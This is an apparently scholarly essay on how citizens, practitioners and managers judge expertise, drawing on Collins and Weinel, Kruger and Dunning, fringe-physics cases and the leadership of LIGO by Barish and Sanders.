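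## Judging experts by social knowledge

Most people who have to choose between experts cannot test them or follow their technical arguments, but they know something about people and institutions. In *Transmuted Expertise*, Collins and Weinel (2011) describe how people turn this social knowledge into a technical verdict, such as that a vaccine is safe, which is why they call the expertise transmuted.

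Collins and Weinel expect judgements based on social knowledge to be more reliable the closer the judge is to the experts. Ubiquitous discrimination, which every citizen has, is therefore the weakest form. Local discrimination is better, and domain-specific discrimination, which practitioners use on one another, is the best. Sociological discrimination is for trained analysts, who are outside the field but know how science is organised.

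### What any citizen can judge

People use ubiquitous discrimination when they put their savings in a bank instead of handing them to a stranger in the street. Collins and Weinel think it also gives the best reason to believe in the Moon landings. Physical scientists usually cite technical details, such as how high the astronauts bounced or the radio blackout when the spacecraft passed behind the Moon. But if NASA had faked the landings, it could have faked these details too. Even space experts could not rely on what they saw on television. After the first Soviet spacewalk in 1965, the American astronaut David Scott wondered what proof there was that the cosmonaut had gone outside.

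The social evidence is stronger. A Moon-landing hoax would have involved so many people that someone would have talked, and the Soviet Union would have exposed it at the slightest suspicion. Soviet silence is good evidence because Soviet experts had every reason to speak and could probably have detected a fake. A citizen who relies on that silence is relying on the technical judgement of a hostile rival. Silence is much weaker evidence when critics have no reason to speak, as when physicists left Weber's 1976 defence of his gravitational-wave results unanswered because they had lost interest.

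Cold fusion was the claim that a simple apparatus could produce nuclear fusion, the Sun's source of energy, at around room temperature. One of its two founders, Martin Fleischmann, was a Fellow of the Royal Society with a strong record, and he kept believing in it. Anyone who judged by credentials or track record would have believed him. Yet by the end of the 1990s, people who knew about cold fusion only from the news could tell that scientists had tried it and given up on it.

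Collins and Weinel say that a scientist from another planet, with only the published papers for and against, would have found the decision harder than the citizen did. The citizen only had to judge whether the scientific community had reached a consensus firm enough to act on. Fleischmann could reasonably persist, because science gives its greatest honours to people who defend a scorned idea and turn out to be right, but it would have been unreasonable for a government to rely on him.

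The MMR scare should have been even easier to judge. At a 1998 news conference, Andrew Wakefield suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, though his paper contained no evidence about the vaccine. According to *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025), epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, knew of no detectable increase in autism in countries that had adopted it. Citizens therefore had to compare a claim with no evidence to one with some. Journalists amplified the scare or, at best, gave both sides equal weight. Collins and Weinel think the public would probably have judged correctly otherwise.

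If this defence of the public is right, the public's judgement depends heavily on reporters. In both cases people inferred scientific opinion from the news. They could get cold fusion right because the coverage reflected what most scientists thought, and many got MMR wrong because the coverage did not.

### Manner, consistency and credentials

Collins and Weinel distrust most of the other cues that citizens use. A cue cannot help anyone decide whether a speaker is right if it stays the same either way. Richard Nixon's dark jaw and tendency to sweat made people think him dishonest, but he looked the same during the Watergate scandal as on his visit to China, which they count among his great achievements. The chairman of Britain's electricity board wore the same baggy suit when he oversold the nuclear flask test as he did when he was probably right.

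Skill in argument seems a better guide, and Goldman gives it some weight. Thomas and Buckmaster report an objection from another philosopher, David Coady, that even the greatest experts cannot answer every challenge because human knowledge is incomplete. Someone with an answer to everything may therefore be fixated on a theory or merely good at rhetoric. Fluency is also easy to produce. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes AI models, built on ten fringe physics papers, that gave misleading answers in professional language.

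People also look for inconsistency, as when they accuse politicians of U-turns. The Cumbrian sheep farmers noticed many contradictions in official advice after Chernobyl, and these did show that the scientists had been too sure of themselves. But good experts change their minds when the evidence changes, and the philosopher David Matheson treats readiness to admit a past mistake as a sign of expertise. A listener who cannot follow the evidence will have trouble telling whether an expert had a good reason to change their mind.

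Collins and Evans rate track record above credentials among their meta-criteria because it shows what an expert has done. But experts on both sides of a serious dispute often have good records, and experts in new fields have none. When the debate about climate change began, for example, there were no "climate scientists". A good record in one area may also mean little in another. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, yet Collins and colleagues note that very few scientists took his later claims about vitamin C and cancer seriously.

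Collins and Evans prefer experience as a criterion because nobody has specialist expertise without it. The criterion is useful for deciding who should take part in a technical discussion, but not for choosing between Fleischmann and his critics, who were all experienced scientists.

### Living near Sellafield

Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast, is the standard example of local discrimination. A reactor fire there in October 1957, when the site was called Windscale, released radioactive material into the surrounding area, as the UK parliamentary Science and Technology Committee's *Devil's bargain?* recounts. Wynne found that people who lived nearby distrusted official statements about the site's safety. Collins and Weinel think this distrust was reasonable, because the residents had spent years comparing what officials said with what happened. People further away had paid less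 attention. The residents could judge the institution by its track record without understanding reactor physics.

Not all neighbours of nuclear sites reach the same verdict, however. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear seen as 'part of the landscape'* describes a British study that interviewed 145 people living near such sites and surveyed 1,326 households. At three sites, according to a news report reposted by the campaign group Stop Hinkley, about a third of residents saw benefits in their local plant and had high trust in its operators, 38% were ambivalent, 16% were opposed, and 12% saw no point in worrying.

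Neighbours have reasons to trust or distrust an operator that are unrelated to its honesty, though some operators may also deserve more trust than others. *Sellafield, Britain's nuclear heartland*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, describes local people who feel powerless over the site but also value the industry's role. To show that neighbours judge better than strangers, researchers would have to compare both groups' opinions with the operator's record, which Collins and Weinel do not do.

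Local knowledge also suits some questions better than others. Residents can notice that officials keep making false promises, or that something is wrong with their water. In Flint, Michigan, a specialist in lead contamination confirmed that river water had leached lead from the pipes, and the city changed its supply. Collins and colleagues count this as a partial success for what they call virtual diversity, in which a specialist learns to understand a community's problems and translates them into scientific terms. A critic they quote complains that the specialist overlooked Legionnaires' disease because he focused on lead. Local knowledge did not help with MMR, because watching one child cannot show whether vaccination raises the rate of autism in a population.

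### The experimenter's regress

Practitioners can follow the technical arguments, so it is less obvious why they need social judgement. Collins explains this by the experimenter's regress, the same problem that makes imitation games hard to check. He introduced it in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, using Weber's search for gravitational waves as an example.

Suppose one group reports gravitational waves and another, with a similar detector, finds none. To tell which detector worked, physicists would have to know whether there were waves to detect, which is what they built the detectors to find out. The problem does not arise in settled science. A student whose thermometer shows water boiling at 60°C at sea level knows the thermometer is faulty, because everyone already agrees on the answer.

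Repeating the experiment may not help, because the first group can always say that the second did it badly. Collins concludes that scientists break out of the regress by considering such things as an experimenter's skill, reputation and institution, and what most colleagues think. According to the *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, his view is that there is usually no rational way out.

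That conclusion is too strong for Weber's case. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) identifies replication as the central issue between Collins and Allan Franklin. Franklin's history of the episode records Weber's programming error and the coincidences he reported between recordings made four hours apart. Other physicists could recognise both as mistakes without knowing whether gravitational waves had reached the detectors. They still had to decide how much these mistakes should count against Weber's other results, which was partly a judgement about Weber.

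### Ten physicists and a fringe paper

Late in 2010, a physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. It argued that LIGO and similar detectors could never work because their light travels through a vacuum and the effect they look for would appear only in a material such as glass. If Clapham was right, a billion-dollar international programme would fail. He worked in a university physics department, and a gravitational-wave physicist told Collins that the paper was professionally done.

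Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists, and ten replied. None had heard of it and none intended to study it further. Two knew the journal and one knew of the author. Only one said he could dismiss the argument at once on purely technical grounds, and he was relying on old calculations whose premises Clapham disputed.

Collins listed eight reasons for ignoring the paper, the first from his own knowledge of the field and the rest from the replies. He then considered which he could have used, as someone fluent in gravitational-wave physics but not trained as a physicist.

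| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could Collins have used it? |
|---|---|
| Physicists' training directs their attention elsewhere | No |
| Subtle features of the style seem wrong | No |
| The physicist has never heard of the journal | No, because he did not know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of |
| The physicist has never heard of the author | No, for the same reason |
| The physicist has never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | No, for the same reason |
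| The author has achieved little in science | No, because he did not know what level of achievement to expect |
| The same few people write for the journal and cite one another | Perhaps, but it is hard to make into a rule |
| It is a typical attack on relativity, a dispute physicists stopped taking seriously long ago | Yes |

An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, say that Collins himself lacked an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They conclude that the reasons are almost entirely tacit and that people learn them mainly through conversation in small groups of experts.

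A later result weakens this conclusion. Collins and his co-authors report in their arXiv filter study that the server's software would have flagged Clapham's paper. The software lacks the social knowledge that comes from talking to physicists, so the text must contain some signs of the paper's status, even if a human outsider would miss them. But it passed Weber's unread 1996 paper, so such signs are not always there.

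Collins also did not send the physicists a sound paper by an unknown author for comparison. They ignore plenty of good work too, and one of them had saved about 800 papers that he had not found time to read. Their refusal to study Clapham's paper therefore proves little by itself. The reasons they gave are better evidence that they could recognise fringe work.

### What a trained outsider can add

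Sociological discrimination tries to give policy-makers some of this ability without the apprenticeship. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, studied fringe physicists through interviews and at their conferences. Mainstream science, they say, keeps a tension between shared authority and individual originality. They list six further characteristics that can mark a group or activity as fringe:

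- The wider community stopped debating its claims long ago.
- It values individual brilliance and does not accept that science also needs shared authority.
- It exists mainly to oppose mainstream science.
- It wants to change what science is, as creationists do when they treat scripture as evidence.
- It breaks the norms of science, as the tobacco industry did when it bought research to create doubt.
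- It addresses the public instead of scientists, as astrology does.

Credentials would not have identified the Natural Philosophy Alliance, a society of dissident physicists, as fringe. At least nine of the 23 presenters at its 2014 conference had doctorates in physics or a related subject. But the presenters shared little except opposition to the mainstream; one might argue for an expanding Earth and another for an electric universe. The alliance also declared that it accepted no authority in science except logic and data. An outsider could have learned most of this from its website. Collins and colleagues object that if scientists followed the alliance's rule, nobody could trust anyone else's observations and science would stop. They advise policy-makers to take a group less seriously if opposition is its main purpose.

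Other groups are harder to place. University parapsychology, which studies claims such as telepathy with careful statistics and peer-reviewed journals, has only the first of the six characteristics. The Thunderbolts Project, which promotes the electric universe, has a shared theory and a joint experimental programme, so it can't be called excessively individualistic. Collins and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and that others could dispute how they classify each group.

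The method is more useful for manufactured disputes. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, distinguishes these from genuine disagreements because they can delay decisions that depend on science. He applies this distinction when he argues that Mbeki's doubts about AZT reflected no live controversy.

Training in sociology does not guarantee the right verdict. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo complain that leading colleagues in science studies sided with the parents who blamed MMR for autism. Some of the evidence they cite shows only that these colleagues thought the parents were asking relevant questions, which is a weaker position. Even so, trained analysts disagreed about how seriously to take a claim that Collins and Weinel think ordinary citizens could have rejected.

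### When the community is wrong

Scientific communities have wrongly dismissed people. For long periods physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory (the study of what the theory means) respectable physics, and journals wrongly rejected work by David Bohm. Research on the foundations later became fashionable and contributed to quantum computing and cryptography. Daniel Shechtman suffered years of ridicule for saying that crystals could have structures that do not repeat regularly, and then won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Coupled superconductors and beyond* (2012) tells Shechtman's story as part of its author's complaint about colleagues' hostility to his own unorthodox ideas about the mind.

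An outsider who applied the six characteristics to Shechtman would probably not have classed him as fringe, since he made a specific claim about crystals and was not campaigning against science. But the outsider could not have concluded from this that Shechtman was right. The Fundamental Fysiks Group, founded at Berkeley in 1975, would have been harder to judge. Its members were mostly working physicists, including John Clauser, who later won the Wolf Prize, but they applied quantum theory to telepathy. David Kaiser, a historian of the group, credits people like them with work that proved valuable to physics. Anyone who dismissed the group for its interest in telepathy would have dismissed that work too.

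Gradowski (2024) argues in *Fringe Theories* that many celebrated theories began as fringe ideas and that ridicule delayed important research. This is a good reason for scientists to tolerate dissent, but it does not help an outsider choose which dissenter to believe, because a list of vindicated ideas leaves out the dismissed ideas that were wrong.

An outsider can, however, find out how a community reached its verdict. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) describes conference organisers who refused to invite the cosmologist Jayant Narlikar because they considered his theory dead. Its author, who had proposed the invitation, says that most scientists who call such theories dead have never read a paper about them and are repeating what colleagues told them. He was a party to the dispute, but if he is right, the number of scientists who reject a theory is a poor guide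 to how many have examined it, since many of the rejections may originate with the same few people.

Hasty screening causes similar problems. Moderators at arXiv have less than a day, and sometimes only four hours, to flag a paper, and Nautilus reports that the site sometimes filters out credible ideas. *Automating the Horae* (2016) quotes a scientist who criticised an unorthodox paper for not using the language of modern mathematical physics, but added that this was a separate question from whether its ideas were right.

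An idea that specialists tested and rejected is less likely to be true than one they never examined. Neutrino physicists tested Weber's theory of crystal detectors before rejecting it, but the ten physicists in Collins's survey did not test Clapham's argument. The comparison has limits, because specialists cannot examine everything and mostly ignore the ideas they think least likely to be true.

Collins accepts that experts who judge in this way will sometimes be wrong, and he does not claim that Clapham's physics is mistaken. His argument is about what to do in the meantime. He thinks that even Clapham, if he had to set policy without knowing whether he was the dissenter or one of the majority, would agree that his paper should not change the direction of the detector programme. This is persuasive for a decision as consequential as abandoning LIGO. It is a much weaker reason to refuse Clapham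 a small grant or a place at a conference, where being wrong about him would do little harm.

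## Technical connoisseurship and downward discrimination

One of the ten physicists who ignored Clapham's paper dismissed it on technical grounds, judging the argument rather than its author or the journal. Collins and Evans call this downward discrimination when the judge knows more about the subject than the author. A chess teacher does the same when she sees that a pupil's attack will fail.

Technical connoisseurship is the ability to judge a kind of work from experience of it, without being able to produce it. Collins and Evans have in mind people like an art critic who is not an artist. An architect can also recommend tiles without having laid one. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* quote the definition, "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". A connoisseur has looked at many paintings or buildings and talked with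 the people who make and judge them, and so knows what those people count as a fault.

Technical connoisseurship and downward discrimination are both ways of judging the substance of the work. A critic can assess an unsigned painting and a physicist can find the mistake in an anonymous paper, but a citizen who relies on reputation cannot judge work without a name on it. According to the notes, however, people can judge substance only when they understand more than the person they are judging. Social judgement does not have this limit, so a citizen can suspect a Nobel laureate of dishonesty as easily as they can suspect a salesman.

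### The argument that nobody can judge upward

The argument for this limit has four steps:

1. Telling good work from better work takes the standards by which the better work is better.
2. Someone who understands less than either worker lacks those standards.
3. This person therefore cannot rank the two workers by their work.
4. Noticing the failure would take the same standards, so the person may not notice it.

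A club chess player can see that a beginner has left a queen undefended. When a grandmaster gives up a queen to force checkmate several moves later, the club player may mistake the sacrifice for the same blunder.

Critics rank painters who all paint far better than they do, which would contradict the argument only if judging required manual skill rather than understanding. A critic knows the conventions for judging paintings, and those are the standards the argument requires. But a critic who learned the conventions from existing work has the same problem as the club player when a painter breaks them for a good reason, and so does an architect when a tiler proposes an unfamiliar adhesive.

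Collins ran into this limit when he marked down a physicist's correct answer about the Einstein Telescope. But his marks still separated the specialists from the other scientists, so he could usually recognise specialist knowledge, even when it was more current than his own. The argument is too absolute, because a judge who understands part of a subject knows some of its standards and can apply them to people who understand more.

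### Whether people recognise better performers

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to judge it, whether the work is their own or someone else's. In their first experiment, 65 Cornell University students rated 30 jokes, and their ratings were compared with those of professional comedians. The quarter of students who agreed least with the comedians scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Kruger and Dunning found similar overestimates in grammar and logic, and linked them to difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

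These figures are about how people judge themselves, and critics argue that they are less dramatic than they look. An article in Fortune (2023) points out that in the logic test the bottom quarter averaged 10 correct answers out of 20 and the top quarter 17, while both groups guessed they had about 14 right. It also reports that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well in research by the article's author and colleagues. Other critics attribute the whole effect to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme estimates. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites later experiments, and some of Kruger and Dunning's own, as evidence against this explanation.

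Even mildly overestimating their own ability affects how people judge others. A student who got 10 answers right but believes they got 14 will think that someone who got 17 is only slightly better.

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, a selective review of mostly experimental research, concluded that most people fail to recognise superior ideas and genius in others. Organisations therefore have trouble identifying their best experts, and asking a crowd can mislead them when too few of its members can recognise the best idea. In the summary of a talk, Dunning calls this the "predicament of the flawed evaluator". *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes the same problem in teams, whose members quickly spot the weakest performers but may mistake the best performer's decisions for errors.

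One likely cause is that people treat agreement with themselves as a sign of expertise. *Epistemic spillovers* describes an experiment in which participants evaluated financial assets and saw other people's judgements of the same assets. They revised their opinions of the others' expertise even before learning what the assets were worth, taking their own judgements into account. Irrelevant disagreements can also mislead people. The paper's own finding is that learning someone's political views makes people worse at assessing that person's expertise on non-political tasks.

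A simple calculation gives an idea of how badly this method works. Suppose that a judge answers a proportion *p* of yes-or-no questions correctly, that another person answers a proportion *q* correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

Proportion of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

| How often the judge is right | Agreement with someone who is right 70% of the time | Agreement with someone who is right 90% of the time |
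|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 40% | 46% | 42% |

A judge who is right 60% of the time agrees more often with the better person, but the difference is so small that this judge would need roughly 20 times as many questions to detect it as a judge who is right 90% of the time. On questions the judge usually gets wrong, the better person looks worse. In practice, different people's mistakes are also often related. Someone who shares all the judge's mistakes will always agree with the judge, and so will look better than any expert.

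Confidence can also mislead people who use it to choose between experts and novices. The Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person* describes a fingerprint test in which novices classified nearly 69% of the trials correctly and experts nearly 76%. But the novices were more confident, with an average rating of 3.1 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the experts.

*Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* reports that expertise made judges more accurate about high-level competitions but less accurate about low-level ones. The proposed explanation is that experts get used to nearly ideal performances and become worse at distinguishing between performances far below that level. A grandmaster may therefore be a poor choice to rank beginners, though this does not imply that a grandmaster cannot tell a beginner from a master.

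### Work that others can check

The argument against judging upward fails when a less skilled person already has the relevant standard. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, but finding those factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. A mathematician might instead notice that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but the person checking the answer doesn't need to know this trick.

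According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, checking work usually takes the same knowledge as doing it, or similar knowledge. The paper gives the example of students learning to factor quadratic equations. But a student who doesn't know how to factor *x*² − 5*x* + 6 can still check the answer (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) by multiplying it out.

Some claims are harder to check, even in arithmetic. The number 8,053 has no factors except itself and 1, but a checker who tries the primes in order has to test all 24 up to 89 to confirm this.

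Experts can sometimes help other people judge difficult work by explaining it in small steps. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to follow one. Teaching also helps. Kruger and Dunning found that training in logic made students better at recognising their own limitations. Courts give little opportunity for either. *Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts* lists the obstacles in trials: lay people lack the knowledge to analyse the evidence, experts have difficulty explaining their methods clearly, and procedure limits how closely anyone can examine them.

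People who do not understand a piece of work can also judge it by its results, such as whether a bridge stands or a patient recovers. GBH's *Is Wine Tasting Junk Science* (2014) retells a story that the philosopher David Hume used to defend refined taste. Two brothers taste a wine, and one notices a hint of leather and the other a trace of iron. Nobody takes them seriously until the keg is empty and a key on a leather string turns up at the bottom. Anyone could see the key, but without it the other drinkers could not have told refined taste from pretence. GBH also mentions studies that purport to show that even wine experts are unreliable.

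But a result is only as informative as the test that produced it. Britain's nuclear flask survived its staged train crash, but the missing rails and wheels may have made the test too easy. Collins later showed a film of the crash to university audiences and asked them to criticise it. Collins and Evans report that these audiences never noticed the flaws Greenpeace's experts had pointed out, although they were visible on the screen.

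A research strategy is hard to check and slow to produce results. Even the detection of gravitational waves did not settle Collins's argument with Barish, because nobody can run LIGO again with more early research to see whether that would have saved time or money. Grant reviewers have an even harder task, since they choose between strategies before anyone has tried them.

### Why critics may be better judges of art than of science

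Collins and Evans compared critics with scientists because of an objection to their 2002 paper. They had argued that only the core-set should decide what is true in an esoteric science. Steven Yearley, who refereed the paper, asked whether they would also restrict who could judge Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery in London had exhibited as art. The equivalent of the core-set would be people with the right training and enough experience of galleries. Those people are critics, who have interactional expertise, rather than artists.

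Collins and Evans replied that art and science may differ in this respect. Art is meant for people to experience, so those with special experience of viewing it may be better judges than those who create it. Science is less obviously meant for an audience, so the scientists who do it may have a stronger claim to judge it than critics have. Collins and Evans also allowed that the circle of judges for art might extend beyond critics. "I know what I like" is a reasonable thing to say about a painting but a strange thing to say about a theory. In a 2000 conference paper, Collins wrote that scientists must try to limit how readers can interpret their papers, while some artists and poets hope for interpretations they did not expect.

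If this is right, judging upward is less of a problem in art, because a painting may have no quality beyond what experienced viewers can find in it. Kruger and Dunning similarly had no standard for jokes beyond expert judgment. Eight comedians rated the jokes, but one comedian's ratings differed so much from the others' that the researchers excluded them. They also conceded that the low-scoring students might have had their own idea of what is funny. They tested logic next because its questions have definite right answers.

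The contrast works best for sciences that hardly anyone outside the field uses, such as gravitational-wave physics, which are the kind Collins and Evans had in mind. Much other technical work has users, who experience its results somewhat as viewers experience a painting.

### Engineering, medicine and software

People who cross a bridge can judge whether it is convenient and whether they like how it looks. They can see that it stands, but not how close it is to falling, which depends on loads it may not have carried yet. They also can't tell whether a cheaper design would have been just as safe. To judge either, they need an engineer who understands the design at least as well as the person who made it.

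In medicine, even other doctors can find it hard to judge a specialist. A psychiatrist who had worked in physician peer review asked, in a review of the 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, how a psychiatrist knows who is a good surgeon. One patient's recovery is weak evidence, because some patients recover without treatment and others die despite excellent surgery. Recovery rates across many patients are better evidence, but a surgeon who accepts the most difficult cases may have worse rates than a mediocre colleague. Correcting for this takes some knowledge of medicine and statistics, but not the ability to operate.

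Patients are better judges than doctors of how to weigh a treatment's benefits and risks in their own lives. Thomas and Buckmaster describe an argument by Zoltan Majdik and William Keith that patients are experts on this, however little they know about the illness. This makes medicine partly like art, since the patient has to live with the result. But this expertise does not help the patient judge whether the doctor has estimated the risks correctly.

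Users can check much of what software does. Someone who could not write a sorting program can read a list of names and see whether they are in order. But making sure the program will sort every possible list requires understanding how it works, and a security flaw can stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Judging whether other programmers will be able to change the code easily in five years is more like judging a research strategy, because the answer comes late and hardly anyone writes the same program a second way to compare.

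## Referred expertise: judging one field from experience in another

Research strategies are hard to judge even for people who work in the field, yet the leader of a large science project often comes from a different field. Barry Barish, who took over LIGO in 1994, was a particle physicist and had never worked on gravitational waves. Collins and Evans call what such leaders bring referred expertise, meaning contributory expertise gained in one field and applied indirectly in another. The name is modelled on referred pain, which people feel in a different part of the body from the injury.

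A particle physicist's knowledge of particles is little help in building an interferometer, but a feel for technical work is supposed to carry over. Someone who has built one large instrument has a rough idea of how long the next will take and how experts argue when defending a design. They may also be able to tell whether an engineer's confidence comes from tests or from hope, and whether a fault will take a few months to fix or will end the project.

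### Particle physicists at LIGO

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, describe directing a new project of this kind as apparently impossible. Directors have to make technical decisions about sciences they have never contributed research to, and the scientists who do contribute have to respect those decisions. After interviewing two directors, Collins and Sanders conclude that managers do it by combining referred expertise with interactional expertise in the new field.

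Gary Sanders, a particle physicist, became LIGO's project manager in 1994. He then managed the design and construction of the Thirty Meter Telescope from 2004 until the beginning of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders retires from managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. His experience makes the paper well informed, but two interviews can only show how directors explain their own success. Interviews that Barish and Sanders gave in 1998 are a useful check because neither of them knew then whether LIGO would work.

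Both men had been designing a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993. When Caltech asked Barish to lead LIGO a few months later, he took a month to decide. He said in his oral history for Caltech that he worked hard but "learned far too little". LIGO's staff gave him a proposal from 1989 to read, but most of what they had learned since was in private filing cabinets. He had planned to accept only if he could see that the project would succeed, but he ended up accepting because he could not prove to himself that it would fail.

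Barish could judge some things quickly, such as the cost of the buildings and the vacuum system. He had also read many reviews of particle physics projects, so he could tell that LIGO's two recent reviews were exceptionally bad. And he could see that its lasers were out of date, because LIGO was still using gas lasers while every other gravitational-wave project had chosen solid-state ones. He compared gas lasers to the vacuum tubes in old radios. He said this was obvious to him, even though he had never had anything to do with the subject.

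The control system took more understanding. LIGO's mirrors hang from wires, and sensors and small magnets keep them aligned. Correcting the tilt of one mirror changes its distance from another, so the fifteen or twenty adjustments all affect one another. Barish had met a simpler version of this problem on a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator. One "magic operator" there knew that turning one knob meant turning another, but he couldn't quite write down how. A person can learn to manage two knobs this way but not twenty, so Barish replaced as much of LIGO's electronics as he could with digital circuits that a computer could adjust. The analogy was good because he could say what the two machines had in common and where they differed.

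He found people harder to judge. The MIT scientists on the project were new to him, and he said it was easier to talk to colleagues he knew how to read. When the program officer at the National Science Foundation, which funded the project, told Sanders that the agency wanted LIGO to go ahead, Sanders believed him partly because he had known him since the early 1970s. What looks like a general skill in judging scientists may therefore come partly from knowing particular scientists.

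After two or three visits, Sanders and Barish agreed that LIGO would be easier to build than their Super Collider detector. In Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders* (1998), Sanders admits that this may sound like hubris. With construction about 90% complete, he called noise and control "hard to quantify and hard to predict", but he saw nothing to stop LIGO from reaching its design sensitivity by the end of 2001. Barish was aiming for 2002, but he doubted that he had allowed enough time and said he was still "very much scared". LIGO reached its design sensitivity in 2005. Their experience of other big machines seems to have helped them judge the construction well, but it was a poor guide to how long it would take to make a new kind of instrument quiet enough.

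Referred expertise was only part of what they used. In 2020 Barish told CERN Courier that LIGO had plenty of people who understood physics and interferometers, and that the main challenge was finding experts who could develop the difficult new technologies. In *Gravitational-Wave Scientists*, he calls physicists "presumptuous" and says they assume they can outdo everyone at everything. Instead of inventing his own management methods, he read at length about professional management and bridge construction.

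### Judging the work and judging the people

In 2016 Collins and colleagues divided referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is knowledge from one specialty that a person applies to the technical problems of another. Fitting the two specialties together requires at least interactional expertise in the new one. Barish's digital controls are an example, because he had to understand how LIGO's mirrors affected one another before he could use what he remembered of the cyclotron.

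Referred discrimination is judgement based on experience general enough to apply to another field without being adapted to it. Collins and colleagues describe it as an understanding of scientists rather than of their science. A manager who has dealt with scientists in one specialty uses it with those in another. Their example is a scientist who champions one approach to a problem, insists that everyone else's ideas will fail, and says the favoured idea is simple and ready to use. A skilled manager has heard such claims before and knows when to discount them.

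Sanders had done something close to this before he joined LIGO. In 1994 the director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked him to investigate the laboratory's role in wartime experiments that exposed people to radiation. For eight months he led a group of 25 people, including doctors, physiologists and ethicists, although he said he knew nothing about biology. The appointment shows that the director thought Sanders's skill would transfer, but a check of the group's findings would be stronger evidence that it did.

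Some of LIGO's original staff believed that only those who had been there for years could make the instrument work, because so much "magic" was involved. Barish took such talk as a sign that a project is fundamentally unsound. Anyone can apply this test without knowing what an interferometer is, but it conflicts with Collins's account of expertise. If experts rely heavily on tacit knowledge, a sound science may also depend on long-serving staff.

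A manager who applied the rule too readily would drive out people whose skills the project needed. Barish saw part of this danger and tried to keep the original staff long enough to collect the technical information in their heads and filing cabinets. About 20 of the original 30 or 40 people eventually left. Sanders said that he and Barish never quite understood how to run the project successfully and also make those people feel like productive contributors. Bob Spero was one of those who left. Collins later raised Spero's doubts about noise with Barish.

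Discounting strident champions carries the same risk, since some of them are right. To tell which ones, a manager may have to follow the technical argument, which takes interactional expertise. Referred discrimination is therefore probably safer for deciding whose claims need a closer look than for rejecting claims.

Anyone who appoints managers of technical projects has reason to care whether such managers are special interactional experts or contributory experts who use referred expertise, though Collins and Evans say the answer is unclear and does not seem to matter very much. If fluency in the new field is enough, a sociologist like Collins could in principle run LIGO, but he could not if managers also depend on having built something themselves.

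### Do leaders who have done the work perform better?

Researchers have studied whether experience of the work helps a leader, but mostly with leaders who stayed in the same line of work. In a 1967 study of scientists' productivity, Frank Andrews and George Farris found that the best predictor of a researcher's creative performance was the technical ability of the group's leader, ahead of the leader's skill at motivating people and the freedom staff had. A 1975 study by Barnowe found the same. But able leaders may attract able researchers, which would produce this pattern even if the leaders did nothing useful.

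The management researcher Amanda Goodall has made the fullest case for "expert leaders", her term for leaders who have been good at their organisation's core business. *Make Your Experts Your Leaders*, an extract from her book on the subject, opens with the airline pilot who landed on the Hudson River after losing power. He saved his passengers by flying well, which is little evidence that he would have been good at managing other pilots. Her statistical studies are more relevant.

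| Setting | What the researchers compared | Result | Main difficulty in calling it cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals (Goodall, 2011) | The careers of 300 chief executives, from the 100 top-rated hospitals in each of three specialties | Hospitals led by doctors ranked higher | It is a snapshot, and better hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors as leaders |
| Universities (Goodall, 2009) | Research quality before and after a new head arrived | Quality improved more under heads who were accomplished scholars | A university that plans to invest in research may choose a scholar for that reason |
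| US professional basketball (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) | Coaches' own playing careers and the results of about 15,000 games | Former star players made the best coaches | Star players may get to choose the more promising teams |

Goodall says that the hospital study does not establish that doctors are better at running hospitals than professional managers. The university study is stronger because the improvement came after the leader was appointed. The basketball study has the clearest measure of success, since nobody disputes who won a game. But leaders were not assigned at random in any of the three studies, so organisations that were already doing well may have attracted distinguished leaders.

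Google's research on its own managers is evidence against this. Fortune's *Why bosses don't need to know all the answers* (2011) reports that the company ranked eight behaviours of good managers by importance, and technical expertise came last. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because technical expertise still made the list, and if nearly all of a software company's managers already have plenty of it, differences in how well they manage will depend on other things.

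These studies provide less evidence about moving between fields. The basketball coaches had all played the game they coached, but a heart surgeon who runs a hospital is also responsible for its cancer ward, and a historian who runs a university is responsible for its physicists. The hospital and university results are therefore compatible with some transfer between neighbouring specialties, although neither study separated leaders who knew a department's work from those who knew only a neighbouring specialty.

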